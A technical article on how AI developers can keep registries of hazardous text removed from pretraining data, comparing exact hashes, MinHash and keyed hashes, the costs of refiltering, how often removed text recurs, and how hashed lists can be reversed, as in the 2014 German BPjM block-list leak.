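# How to keep a registry of hazardous text removed from AI training data without creating a new hazard

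## What a registry of removed text is, and how it can do harm

A registry of removed text is a record of documents that a developer of AI language models took out of its training data, kept so that the developer can recognise them if they return. The developer removes documents it thinks a model should not learn from, such as papers that bear on making biological weapons. The registry may be a small file of codes or a full archive of the dangerous text. Either form creates a new risk, because someone who steals the registry, or is just allowed to query it, may find out where the dangerous text is or read it.

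### Why developers remove text before training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes an enormous body of text, mainly from the web. Developers can later train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that methods for deleting the knowledge afterwards often leave some behind or damage other abilities. Filtering instead drops documents before pretraining begins, using word lists and classifiers (programs that score each document for danger) to pick them out.

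The measured benefit of filtering ranges from modest to large. Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25, and scores on standard benchmarks did not drop significantly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for biology. Its filtered models scored at about the level of chance on one form of the test. They also stayed below an unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text.

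Commercial developers filter too, though not always for weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), filtering pretraining data is half of the safety work on the Beam model. So far the filter targets mostly personal data and not-safe-for-work material, and detection of individual harms is still to come.

O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a running series of posts, has since cautioned against treating filtering as a complete answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. An attacker who has the missing text can retrain the model on it or paste it into the prompt. Filtering's protection therefore depends partly on that text being hard to assemble, and a registry lists it.

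### Two ways the text comes back

Developers train new models on newer data, and removed text can get into that data by two routes.

One is the next crawl, the next round of automated collection of web pages. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes its crawls for anyone to download, releases a new one roughly every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl held 2.14 billion pages. Only 0.7 billion came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so about two-thirds were revisits.

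Some of those pages will have changed in the meantime, but many will not have. The Allen Institute for AI reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it pooled 104 Common Crawl releases to train an open language model. After basic cleaning, 38.7 billion documents remained, of which 67 per cent were exact duplicates. Once those were removed, 23 per cent of the rest were near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer.

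The other route is the developer's own chatbot. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from six large US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' conversations by default. A user who pastes a dangerous paper into a chat may therefore add it to the data for a later training run. Anthropic keeps chats for five years unless the user has opted out of training, and all six developers appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

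The two routes occasionally join. For a time, OpenAI posted users' shared conversations on pages that search engines could index, and King and colleagues found Amazon doing the same with the users' names removed. A web crawler could collect these pages like any others.

### What a registry can store

A registry can hold any of four things, alone or in combination.

- An exact hash is a short fixed-length code computed from a text, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256 method. Identical texts always give the same code, while a change of one character gives a completely different one.
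- A MinHash fingerprint starts from a document's shingles, which are its short runs of consecutive words or characters, and keeps the smallest value that each of several hash functions gives on them. Documents that share most of their shingles will agree on most of these smallest values, so the fingerprint can match an edited copy.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, such that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. It can match a passage that somebody has reworded from start to finish.
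- The original text is the removed document itself, kept in an archive. From it the holder can compute any of the other three at any time, and a person can read it to check whether the removal was right.

Shingles are easiest to grasp from a small case. "The cat sat on the mat" contains four three-word shingles. Replace "mat" with "rug" and three of the four survive, while one new one appears. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles two documents share divided by the number found in either:

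J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity here is 3/5, or 0.6. In an 800-word document, the same kind of edit barely lowers the similarity. Changing one word in the middle affects three of the 798 shingles, which gives 795/801, or above 0.99. The exact hashes of the two versions would be completely different.

Developers already routinely use hashes and MinHash to delete duplicates from training data. The pipeline in *CCNet* (2019) stores a 64-bit hash of every paragraph in a crawl, and the one in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses MinHash to find approximate copies. A developer who wants a registry in either format therefore has most of the software. In a registry, however, the codes stand for text that somebody thought dangerous, and the developer keeps them for years.

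### A running example

Suppose a developer has removed one million documents, each about 5,000 characters (800 words) long. Together they come to about 5 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The developer now wants to find any copies in a crawl of 12.7 billion documents.

The size of the crawl comes from *Olmo 3*, whose pool of web text held about that many documents after exact duplicates were removed (the main text rounds the number to 12.8 billion). After all deduplication, the average document in that pool was about 3,800 bytes long. The removed documents in the example are about a third longer than that, which seems reasonable for technical writing.

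The registry has one entry for every 12,700 documents in the crawl. Checking every entry against every document would take 12.7 quadrillion comparisons, so a usable format has to allow quick lookup.

### Content and selection information

A registry can disclose the content of the removed documents, such as the steps of a protocol or a genetic sequence. It can also disclose selection information, meaning which of many public documents experts judged dangerous.

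*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) makes a similar distinction in general terms. A data hazard arises when specific data spread, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to especially potent ideas or data, even if the material is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the best of countless ways to do harm, so anyone who narrows the search helps the adversary.

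A list of codes for public web pages can therefore do harm even though the pages are already online. In the running example, a thief who can match the codes against a public crawl has only one million pages to read instead of 12.7 billion, because the list shows which pages were removed.

The cost of doing such sorting legitimately gives some idea of its value. WMDP is a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, published with a collection of related scientific papers, 24,453 of them in biology. Its datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues cite this figure when they argue that good data may become the main bottleneck for anyone trying to put removed knowledge back into a model. The sum covers both the questions and the papers, so it doesn't give a price per document, and they concede that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on a dangerous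 dataset relates to its effect. A list of truly dangerous papers would require scarcer expertise than WMDP, which is a deliberately mild stand-in for dangerous knowledge. That mildness is also why EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog summary of O'Brien and colleagues' work, could be fairly open about the data.

The makers were careful about what they released, even for the mild version. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that they dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls.

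The more precisely a developer's filter picks out hazardous text, the more a thief gains from its list of removals. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents, many of them benign, so a record of those documents would shorten a search only about twelvefold. In the running example, the record would shorten it by a factor of 12,700. Secrecy may add to the list's value because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is worth having.

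Lists of unwanted material are not inherently hazardous. For example, Common Crawl publishes every legal opt-out request it receives from publishers. Readers learn who objected to being crawled, which does not help them build a weapon.

Storing the removed text, rather than only its hash, adds the most risk when the registry holds the only copy or one of very few. If a page has vanished from its website but survives in an old public crawl, a patient thief can still use the hash to find it. But if only the developer's own crawler collected the page, or a user pasted the document into a private chat, the thief has no public crawl to check the hash against and would need the archived text. An archive built from chats may also hold users' health details and other personal information alongside the dangerous passage, and may keep them past the date when the developer would otherwise have deleted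 the conversation.

### Who might misuse a registry

In the simplest case, a thief copies the file. The holder can't limit or log guesses made on the thief's own machine, and the thief can wait for better methods of attack.

A permitted user can learn what is on the registry without having a copy of it. For example, a second developer might be allowed to submit its own documents and learn which of them are listed. Every "yes" about a public document gives that developer selection information. A dishonest user could submit much of the published literature on a pathogen, keep the hits, and so rebuild the relevant part of the list. This takes many queries, which gives the registry's holder a chance to notice.

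Insiders are harder to guard against, since they may hold the secret keys, see the text during review and know why each text was removed. More people can have such access than outsiders would expect. King and colleagues cite press interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and routinely had access to information that identified the users.

Someone may be able to find the dangerous documents without the registry by comparing published datasets. If a developer publishes its filtered training set, and the crawl behind it is public, the dangerous documents are among those in the crawl but not in the set. Ordinary cleaning removes many other documents too. For *Olmo 3*, the cleaning steps before deduplication, which target things like spam, very short pages and languages other than English, removed 84.6 per cent of 252.6 billion documents. But an open developer may well publish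 the code for those steps, and a reader can then rerun them and rule out the documents they remove, leaving a smaller set that includes the dangerous ones. Restricting access to the registry gains little for a developer that has published all of this.

The last adversary wants to add false entries to the registry. If several developers rely on one registry, a false entry can remove a document, such as a news report or a rival's product manual, from all their models' training data at once. Filtering is well suited to suppressing specific information, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, and anyone who manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A registry that stores only hashes is especially vulnerable because nobody can tell from a hash what text it bans.

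### Four measures

The storage formats can be compared on four measures. The first is storage, the size of the file for one million entries. Size hardly limits the choice at this scale, because even the full text takes only 5 gigabytes, but a smaller file is quicker to steal.

The next measure is the share of returning copies that a format catches. It has to be counted separately for identical, edited and rewritten copies, because a format may catch nearly all of one kind and none of another.

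Matching will also catch some harmless documents, and the crawl is so large that even a low error rate affects many of them. If a method wrongly matches one harmless document in 10,000, it will flag 1.27 million, more than the number of entries in the registry. At one in a million, it will flag 12,700. Losing 1.27 million documents would have almost no effect on a training run, because they make up only 0.01% of the crawl. But the errors matter if they fall mostly on ordinary medicine and biology, or if a person has to review each match.

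The remaining measure is what a thief learns. This includes both how much of the removed text they can reconstruct from the file alone and how many of the million documents they can identify in a public crawl.

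## What a registry adds to running the filter again

A developer that filters its training data can already catch returning text by running the same filter on the next crawl. If neither the filter nor the document has changed, the document will get the same score and the filter will remove it again. An exact hash of the document adds no protection in that case, because it matches only identical text, and it creates a risk that somebody could steal the list of hashes.

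A developer with a registry still has to run the filter on a new crawl to find dangerous documents that weren't in earlier crawls, because the registry lists only past removals.

### What it costs to filter again

The pipeline that O'Brien and colleagues built for biology can be used to estimate how much compute it takes to run the filter again. It first checks documents against a word list, which takes little compute, and then runs a classifier on only the documents the list caught.

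The researchers made the word list by using a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP collection. The model then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. A document that contains fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data, and 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents did.

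The other 8.42 per cent go to the classifier, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. It scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The classifier's 198,184 training examples included WMDP papers, versions of those papers that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams and articles, and ordinary web pages. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the word list catches.

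Building and running both stages took about 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train one model. Most of that was one-off work, such as generating examples for the classifier. The filtering runs alone took about 0.25 per cent.

However, counting only computation understates the cost of filtering. The full run used 80 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train a model. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate *Olmo 3* uses for its own training, the run would cost about $5,800. If it covered both of the study's training sets, some 499 million documents, then filtering the 12.7 billion documents in the running example at the same cost per document would come to just under $150,000.

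The registry would save almost none of the cost of running the filter again. Even if the whole cost came from the 8.42 per cent of documents that reach the classifier, skipping a million of them would save about $140. A developer could save much more by storing a hash and the filter's result for every document, including harmless ones, and skipping all exact repeats. The hashes would take up about 400 gigabytes, and the part of the record that marks rejected documents would be as sensitive as any registry.

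### An unchanged filter repeats its mistakes

If a filter misses a dangerous document and an expert later finds it in the training data, the same filter will miss it again in the next crawl. A registry can record the expert's decision. The value of a registry therefore depends a good deal on how often filters are wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues built a word list that caught 98 per cent of the relevant test documents. At that rate, it would miss 20,000 documents in a crawl with a million dangerous ones. The real number could well be higher, since many of the test documents were papers of the same kind as those used to build the list. The researchers did not measure accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

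False alarms were far more common. Only 44 per cent of the test documents that the word list flagged were relevant. Adding the classifier helped, but the two-stage filter still removed an article on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

Larger models do not necessarily fix this. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful (1 is perfect). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written description of harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers had it recheck what the small one flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than models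 trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. The researchers suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones in their test. If so, a high F1 score on synthetic text is weak evidence that a classifier will work well on a crawl.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports worse results from an audit of real pretraining documents. Of 975 documents that a general safety classifier had rated as severe, a second round of annotation confirmed 2.7 per cent and found 61 per cent benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and domain ownership lookups. The developers had chosen a threshold that favoured coverage because false alarms did little damage in their method. They audited only documents that the classifier had scored as harmful, so they could not count the harmful documents it had missed.

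Even a few missed documents seem to matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to imitate a less accurate one. When the error rate was low, raising it even slightly made filtering much less effective. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. Filtering quickly lost its effect once a few Spanish stories stayed in the data.

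These models were small, and a language or the whole of medicine is much broader than the knowledge needed for a particular weapon, so the size of the effect for weapons-related text remains uncertain. *DETER* (2026), which studies a different way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, also notes that missed documents stay in the ordinary training data, but it did not vary its classifier's quality to measure their effect.

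A registry can correct only the misses that somebody finds. If reviewers find 500 of the 20,000 dangerous documents that got through, the other 19,500 will get through again. Lowering the classifier's threshold may catch more of them without creating a list. Rathi and Radford found that a very aggressive filter can work well even with a poor classifier, because a large enough model can learn most harmless subjects from the text that remains. However, the model performs somewhat worse on all subjects. A lower threshold also won't catch a dangerous document that the classifier scores as plainly harmless, so an expert's decision about such a document is worth recording.

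### Decisions worth recording

Expert review is the slowest step to repeat. If an expert needs five minutes per document, a million documents take about 83,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. With a registry, the developer can apply each decision to every later copy of the same document.

Review by a language model is cheaper but still expensive for a large corpus. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) used a small model to label 122 million documents from German university websites, which took about 2,000 H100-hours. At that rate, labelling the 12.7 billion documents in the running example would take 208,000 H100-hours and cost over $400,000. A frontier model would cost far more, so a developer would use one only on a small selection of documents and would want to keep the results.

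A separate list of documents that reviewers have cleared would prevent repeated false alarms, and it would be of little use to a thief because it points to harmless text.

Registries also help when the filter changes. O'Brien and colleagues tried two thresholds for their classifier. On the data for the last stage of training, the lower threshold removed about 5 per cent of documents and the higher one about 2 per cent. A developer that switched from the lower to the higher would readmit every document that scored between the two. A registry could keep out any dangerous ones among them.

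But developers often change a filter because it was removing too much. If the registry contains everything the old filter removed, it will keep excluding harmless pages, such as the one about the basketball tournament, for years after the filter is fixed. The developer needs to know which entries were carefully judged to be hazardous and which were only flagged by an old classifier.

A MinHash fingerprint could also match an altered copy to the original when the filter misses it. If a paper contains exactly two terms from the word list and a scanning error garbles one of them, the first stage doesn't flag the copy, so it never reaches the classifier. An added header can move the boundaries between chunks and lower the highest score from just above the threshold to just below it. The filter may miss few such copies, since training on rewritten papers should make a classifier less sensitive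 to changes of form. A developer could check this by editing documents that it has already removed and scoring them again.

Finally, a registry can serve as an audit trail. If each entry has a date, a filter version and a reason, the developer can trace and reverse a bad batch of removals, or show an outside auditor what it took out. Some audits need only totals, such as the number of documents each filter version removed from each source, which would not help a thief find anything. The reasons for individual removals are more sensitive because a thief could use them to sort the list by danger. The developer can store them separately from the list it uses for matching.

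### How often text comes back

A registry is useful only if removed text returns. About three-quarters of the cleaned web documents in *Olmo 3* were duplicates, but that figure is only a rough guide to how often text returns. It includes both pages that recur from one crawl to the next and copies at different addresses in the same crawl. A few very common texts could also account for many of the duplicates, so the total does not give the chance that any particular document will return.

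Idahl and colleagues come closer because they recorded every crawl in which each text appeared. They used 26 crawls of German university websites, made between October 2012 and June 2025. Removing exact duplicates cut the number of web-page texts by 86 per cent, from 786 million to 111 million. Yet only 32 per cent of the distinct web-page texts appeared in more than one crawl, compared with 58 per cent for PDFs. Each crawl captured only about half of the pages it could have reached, so some texts that seem to disappear were probably still online.

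Much of the text a filter processes in a new crawl has already appeared in earlier crawls, even though many individual pages never come back. In the June 2025 crawl, about 60 per cent of the web-page text (measured in tokens) had appeared word for word in an earlier crawl, as had 92 per cent of the PDF text.

However, identical files do not always produce identical text. In August 2026 the researchers tried to download a sample of the documents again and could still get 36 per cent of the web pages and 40 per cent of the PDFs. Only about one in seven of those pages, and one in five of those PDFs, gave exactly the archived text. More than half of the downloaded PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, but the software that converts page images to text often produced slightly different text the second time. The recurrence figures for PDFs avoid this problem because the researchers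 had converted each distinct file only once.

This weakens the argument that an unchanged filter always repeats its result, since the same PDF can reach the filter as different text. It is also a reason to use approximate matching. When the researchers counted any text with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 as a match, the share of downloaded documents that matched rose to about 26 per cent for web pages and 61 per cent for PDFs.

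None of these figures is specific to hazardous documents. Those may return more often than average if they are mainly scientific papers, which tend to circulate as PDFs and stay online, or less often if websites take them down. A developer can measure its own rate by counting how many of the documents it removed last year appear in this year's crawl. That rate would be a better guide to the value of its registry than any figure for the whole web.

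### What to enter

The developer still has to decide which removals to record, and the table compares three rules for doing so. The first two take the shares of pretraining documents removed by versions of O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline and apply them to the crawl in the running example. The third is the running example itself, assuming someone has confirmed that each of its million documents is dangerous. The last column shows how much the list would shorten a thief's search through the crawl.

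| Rule for entry | Share of documents | Entries from 410 million documents | Entries from 12.7 billion documents | Search shortened by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains two or more listed terms | 8.42% | 34.5 million | 1.07 billion | 12 |
| Also scores above the higher classifier threshold | 0.94% | 3.9 million | 119 million | 106 |
| Confirmed as dangerous | 0.008% | 32,000 | 1 million | 12,700 |

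The figures for the larger crawl are rough, because the original 410 million documents had already passed a quality filter and may contain more science than a typical crawl.

The broadest rule has few advantages. Anyone with the word list can easily reproduce nearly all of the registry's entries, so the registry would help only by catching altered copies that no longer contain a listed term. Most of the entries would be harmless documents. With approximate matching, each of these could also cause similar harmless documents to be removed, mainly in biology and medicine.

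A broad list offers only limited protection by hiding the dangerous documents among harmless ones, since a thief can match the entries against a public crawl and run a classifier on the results. The thief would still lack the experts' judgment, which seems to have some value. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on the 80,000 removed documents with the highest classifier scores, the models learned less than they did from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers.

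A narrow list records decisions that the filter could not have made, which makes it more useful than a broader one to both the developer and a thief.

A registry also takes a lot of work to compile. If reviewers confirmed only 2.7 per cent of flagged documents, as in the audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they would have to check 37 million documents to find a million dangerous ones. At five minutes each, that would take about three million hours. A classifier built for one kind of weapon may be more precise than the general one in that audit, but language models would almost certainly still make most of the decisions for a registry of a million entries. A registry checked entirely by human experts would probably be much shorter.

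An even narrower rule avoids duplicating the filter's work by entering only confirmed documents that the current filter misses or barely catches. These entries are especially sensitive because they point to dangerous text that other developers' filters may miss too. But the list need not keep growing. Each time the developer improves the filter, it can run the new version on the listed documents whose text it can still get, and delete the entries that the filter now catches by a wide margin.

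## Exact hashes: cheap matching and a list that can be guessed

With SHA-256, the million entries of the running example take up 32 MB, which fits in the memory of any machine that processes the crawl. But an exact hash matches only text that reappears unchanged, and anyone who has the list and an old crawl can work out which pages are listed.

### From page to lookup

To match a new crawl against the list, the developer first extracts the text from each page by stripping out the HTML, scripts and menus. It then normalises the text, for example by converting it to lower case, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. Finally, it hashes the result and looks up the hash in the list. A computer can go straight to where that hash would be stored, so a lookup takes well under a microsecond however long the list is.

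Hashing is also cheap. At 5 KB each, the crawl's 12.7 billion documents total about 64 TB. A processor core that hashes 1 GB per second would take about 18 hours, which would cost less than a dollar at five cents per core-hour.

The developer can also store shorter codes. Idahl and colleagues kept the first half (128 bits) of each SHA-256 code. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) identified the documents in 101 Common Crawl releases by 64-bit codes from xxHash, a faster function than SHA-256.

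A 64-bit code is long enough to make accidental matches unlikely. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible codes and 1.27 × 10¹⁶ ways to pair a crawl document with a registry entry, so the chance of even one accidental match in the whole crawl is about 1 in 1,450. But xxHash was designed for speed, not resistance to forgery. An adversary could deliberately write a dangerous document with the same code as a rival's product manual, wait for reviewers to list it, and get the manual removed too. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with 128 bits of SHA-256, and a list of those codes takes up only 16 MB.

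### What breaks a match

Any difference that survives normalisation changes the hash, even one that a reader can't see. For example, one copy may end with a line break and the other not, or one may store "é" as a single character and the other as "e" plus an accent. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked for exact duplicates in ClimbMix, a training corpus of 553 million documents, and trimmed the whitespace from both ends of each text before comparing. Without that step, a stray space at either end would have hidden a duplicate.

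Websites also change small parts of a page automatically. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), it is very common for web documents to be identical except for a few fields filled in from a template. If even a date or product name differs, the exact hashes won't match.

Heavier normalisation can recover some of these matches. *CCNet* lower-cases each paragraph, replaces numbers with a 0 and removes all punctuation and accents, so a paragraph in which only the date has changed still matches. However, two laboratory protocols that differ only in their quantities also get the same hash, even if only one of them works. This error is probably acceptable for a registry of hazardous text, since the developer would rarely want to train on the other version.

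Normalisation does not help much when the developer changes its extractor. If one extractor keeps a menu or caption that another drops, the two texts have different codes, so a single switch could stop much of the list from matching. Developers have good reasons to switch. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that extracting text with either resiliparse or trafilatura, instead of using Common Crawl's ready-made text files, raised the trained models' benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points, and that resiliparse ran eight times as fast as trafilatura.

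The developer can keep the old extractor and run it alongside the new one just for matching, which means processing every page twice. The developer can't convert the old codes, and computing new ones would require the original web pages, because even an archive of the removed text holds only what the old extractor kept.

Exact hashing would also have missed most of the web pages that Idahl and colleagues downloaded a second time. With PDFs, the developer can avoid this problem by hashing the file itself before any software converts it to text. Idahl and colleagues first hashed the files, which cut 84.9 million captured PDFs to 15.0 million distinct files. They then hashed the extracted text, which removed another 2.4 million files that had produced the same text as others. A registry could store both hashes for each PDF.

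### Addresses, documents or paragraphs

A developer could avoid extraction by hashing each page's address instead. The list would be just as small, but it would also block whatever later appears at those addresses. *OBELICS* (2023), a dataset built from 25 Common Crawl releases, did not remove duplicates by address when merging repeated crawls, because a page's content may change between crawls.

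An address list also misses copies at other addresses. Idahl and colleagues compared their German-language documents with two published datasets that record addresses, FineWeb2 and FinePDFs. Among web pages, 6.2 per cent had an address that was also in FineWeb2, while 11.3 per cent had a probable near-copy there according to MinHash. Among PDFs, 16.9 per cent matched FinePDFs by address and 15.6 per cent by text. Addresses may therefore be a useful addition for scientific papers in PDF form. They don't help with conversation logs, because pasted text usually has no address.

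Hashing each paragraph separately finds more copies than hashing the whole document. A new header changes only one code, and the developer can recognise a listed passage inside a longer text. If the average document in the running example has ten paragraphs, the list grows to ten million codes, or 320 MB.

Many paragraphs are boilerplate. According to *CCNet*, repeated paragraphs make up 70 per cent of the text in a single crawl. If the registry includes a cookie notice or copyright line from a removed page, it will match millions of harmless pages. The developer has to drop common paragraphs from the list or require several matches before removing a document. *LSHBloom* (2024), a paper on finding duplicates at large scale, describes a similar rule in the DataComp-LM pipeline, which discards a document when the proportion of repeated word sequences in it passes a threshold.

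Paragraph codes also reveal more than whole-document codes. If a removed document was private but quoted a public source, a thief can identify the source. A thief can also guess a short line by trying every plausible number in it, which is practically impossible with an 800-word text. *CCNet*'s normalisation happens to prevent this guessing because it removes numbers before hashing.

### Pasted text in conversation logs

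Users trim, combine and retype what they paste, so exact matching does badly on conversations. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) compared it with MinHash on 13,197 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Byte-exact matching, which involves no normalisation, caught 5.81 per cent of duplicates. MinHash caught 31.32 per cent, using three-word shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.9.

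It is unclear whether these are percentages of all duplicates or of all prompts, but in both cases exact matching found less than a fifth as many duplicates as MinHash. Schelpe's company makes a byte-exact tool, so a commercial bias would have favored exact matching. But some of the MinHash matches may be false, and trimming whitespace or ignoring capitalization would probably have narrowed the gap.

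The test used ordinary prompts, not long pasted documents. Hashing the whole message would probably do even worse on pasted documents, because a user who pastes a paper usually adds a question about it. Paragraph hashes would still match, as long as normalisation removes the line breaks that often come with text copied from a PDF.

### Finding the pages behind the codes

A secure hash is one-way, so nobody can calculate the text from it. A thief also can't guess the full text of an 800-word private document. But most entries in a typical registry are public web pages, which a thief can download as part of an old crawl.

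The thief then carries out a dictionary attack, using the same steps as the developer: extract, normalise, hash and look up. Each match gives the thief the full text of a page that somebody judged dangerous. The hashing takes the same 18 core-hours as the developer's search, because it is the same computation on a different crawl. Downloading 64 TB over a one-gigabit connection takes longer, about six days.

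Having to use the same text extractor as the developer gives little protection against someone who steals the list. A thief who uses the wrong one will miss matches, as the developer would, but an insider knows which one is right. An outsider can take a few pages that are almost certainly on the list and try common extractors on them until a hash matches.

Hashed lists of personal data have the same problem. In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warn companies not to treat hashed identifiers as anonymous. They note that a computer can recover a US Social Security number from its hash in seconds by trying every possibility. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so the crawl in the running example has only about 13 times as many candidates, although each is longer and takes more time to hash.

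In one case the FTC cites, the online counselling service BetterHelp allegedly sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. A registry that one developer shares with another carries much the same risk, because the recipient almost certainly has its own crawl that it could hash and compare.

### The German block list

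Germany has distributed a secret list in this form, and an anonymous hacker reversed it in 2014. The list came from the Bundesprüfstelle für jugendgefährdende Medien (BPjM), a federal agency that decides which media are harmful to young people. The agency publishes its lists of books, films and games but keeps the two parts that cover websites secret, so that nobody can use them to find illegal content, according to the German parliament's research service in *Zugang zu den nicht öffentlichen Teilen der Liste jugendgefährdender Medien* (2021). In 2013 a court in Cologne refused a freedom of information request for access.

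Filters still needed the list to block the sites, so the agency supplied the addresses of listed foreign sites as a file, the BPjM-Modul, to companies that make filtering software. Search engines also agreed to hide the listed sites. According to Motherboard, a home router that used the file hashed the domain of each website a user opened and blocked the site if the hash was on the list. Every such router therefore held a copy of the file, and the hacker obtained it by logging into one.

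In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, the hacker describes the rest of the work. The list used MD5, an old hash function. The hacker tried different spellings of domains likely to be on the list, such as youporn.com, until one matched. The correct method was to put "http://" in front of the domain, leave out "www" and hash the rest of the address separately. Extracting the file and finding this method took two evenings. The hacker then spent several months, though not that many hours in total, collecting large lists of domains and checking them all. Accounts of the number of sites uncovered range from just under 3,000 to about 3,700.

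Publication also exposed errors that nobody outside the agency had been able to see. Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) reports that the list blocked the music database Discogs, while misplaced slashes and typing errors left some intended targets accessible. A German media regulator threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint for linking to the list and asked Neocities, the free web host hosting it, to take it offline. *BPjM-Leak*, a follow-up on the same news site, reports that the host and the hacker agreed to remove the addresses for the time being, but by then, according to Motherboard, copies had spread widely.

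The hacker guessed inputs and compared their hashes, which would have worked just as well against SHA-256. MD5's known flaws therefore made little difference, though Neocities' founder told Motherboard that it had been broken for years. Someone who stole a registry of removed text would have an easier job in one respect, because they could take candidate texts from a public crawl, while the hacker spent months collecting candidates.

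The secrecy mainly kept the list from people who followed the rules. In 2021, members of the German parliament wanted to see the list so they could avoid linking to sites on it. The research service found no legal basis for giving them access, and the agency offered to check individual links instead. The arrangement with the search engines continues, as the government told parliament in *Indizierungspraxis der Bundeszentrale für Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz* (2026).

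### Adding a secret key

The best defence against a dictionary attack is a keyed hash. The developer mixes a secret key, typically 32 random bytes, into every calculation. A thief who has the list but not the key can't compute the code of any candidate page, and so learns little more than the number of entries. The key causes no false matches and adds almost no computing time. The German list could not have used one in the same way, since each router would have needed the key to compute the codes.

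If the thief also steals the key, the list is as easy to reverse as a list of ordinary hashes. The developer should store the key apart from the list, and preferably not on the many machines that process the crawl. It can put the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes keyed hashes without revealing the key. The other machines compute an ordinary hash of each document and send the device only the 32-byte result. At an assumed 10,000 requests per second, one device would need about 15 days for the whole crawl, and ten would need a day and a half. An intruder who could use the device but not extract the key would have to send it billions of guesses, which the developer could notice.

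If only the key leaks, the developer can repair the list without the original text by hashing every stored code again with a new key. Each document checked after that must be hashed with the old key and then the new one. This doesn't help if a thief already has the old list.

If several developers wanted to search their own data for the same entries, each would need the key and could then run the dictionary attack. The same risk applies to any shared hash list, including the lists of known abuse images that the dataset maker LAION has used, unless the parties use blind matching.

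### Slowing down the guesses

Websites protect stored passwords with hash functions that are slow by design. This works because the website computes one hash per login, while a thief has to compute billions. A developer using a registry doesn't have this advantage, because it must hash every document in the crawl.

If each hash takes a tenth of a second, hashing the crawl takes about 353,000 core-hours, or 40 years on a single core, and costs roughly $17,600 at five cents per core-hour. The developer pays this for every new crawl, while a thief pays only once and can save money by hashing only the pages that look suspicious. If a word list like the one O'Brien and colleagues built cuts the crawl to 8.42 per cent of its original size, the thief's bill falls to about $1,500. If the developer filtered the crawl the same way, it would miss any registry entries that the filter failed to flag.

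Websites also add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. If every registry entry had its own salt, the developer would have to hash each crawl document a million times, once per entry, so salting is not feasible.

### Codes that many texts share

A developer can also shorten the codes so much that harmless documents share them with hazardous ones. There are about 16.8 million possible 24-bit codes, so in a crawl of 12.7 billion documents, roughly 757 will share each code. A thief who matches a code can't tell which of the 757 documents the developer meant.

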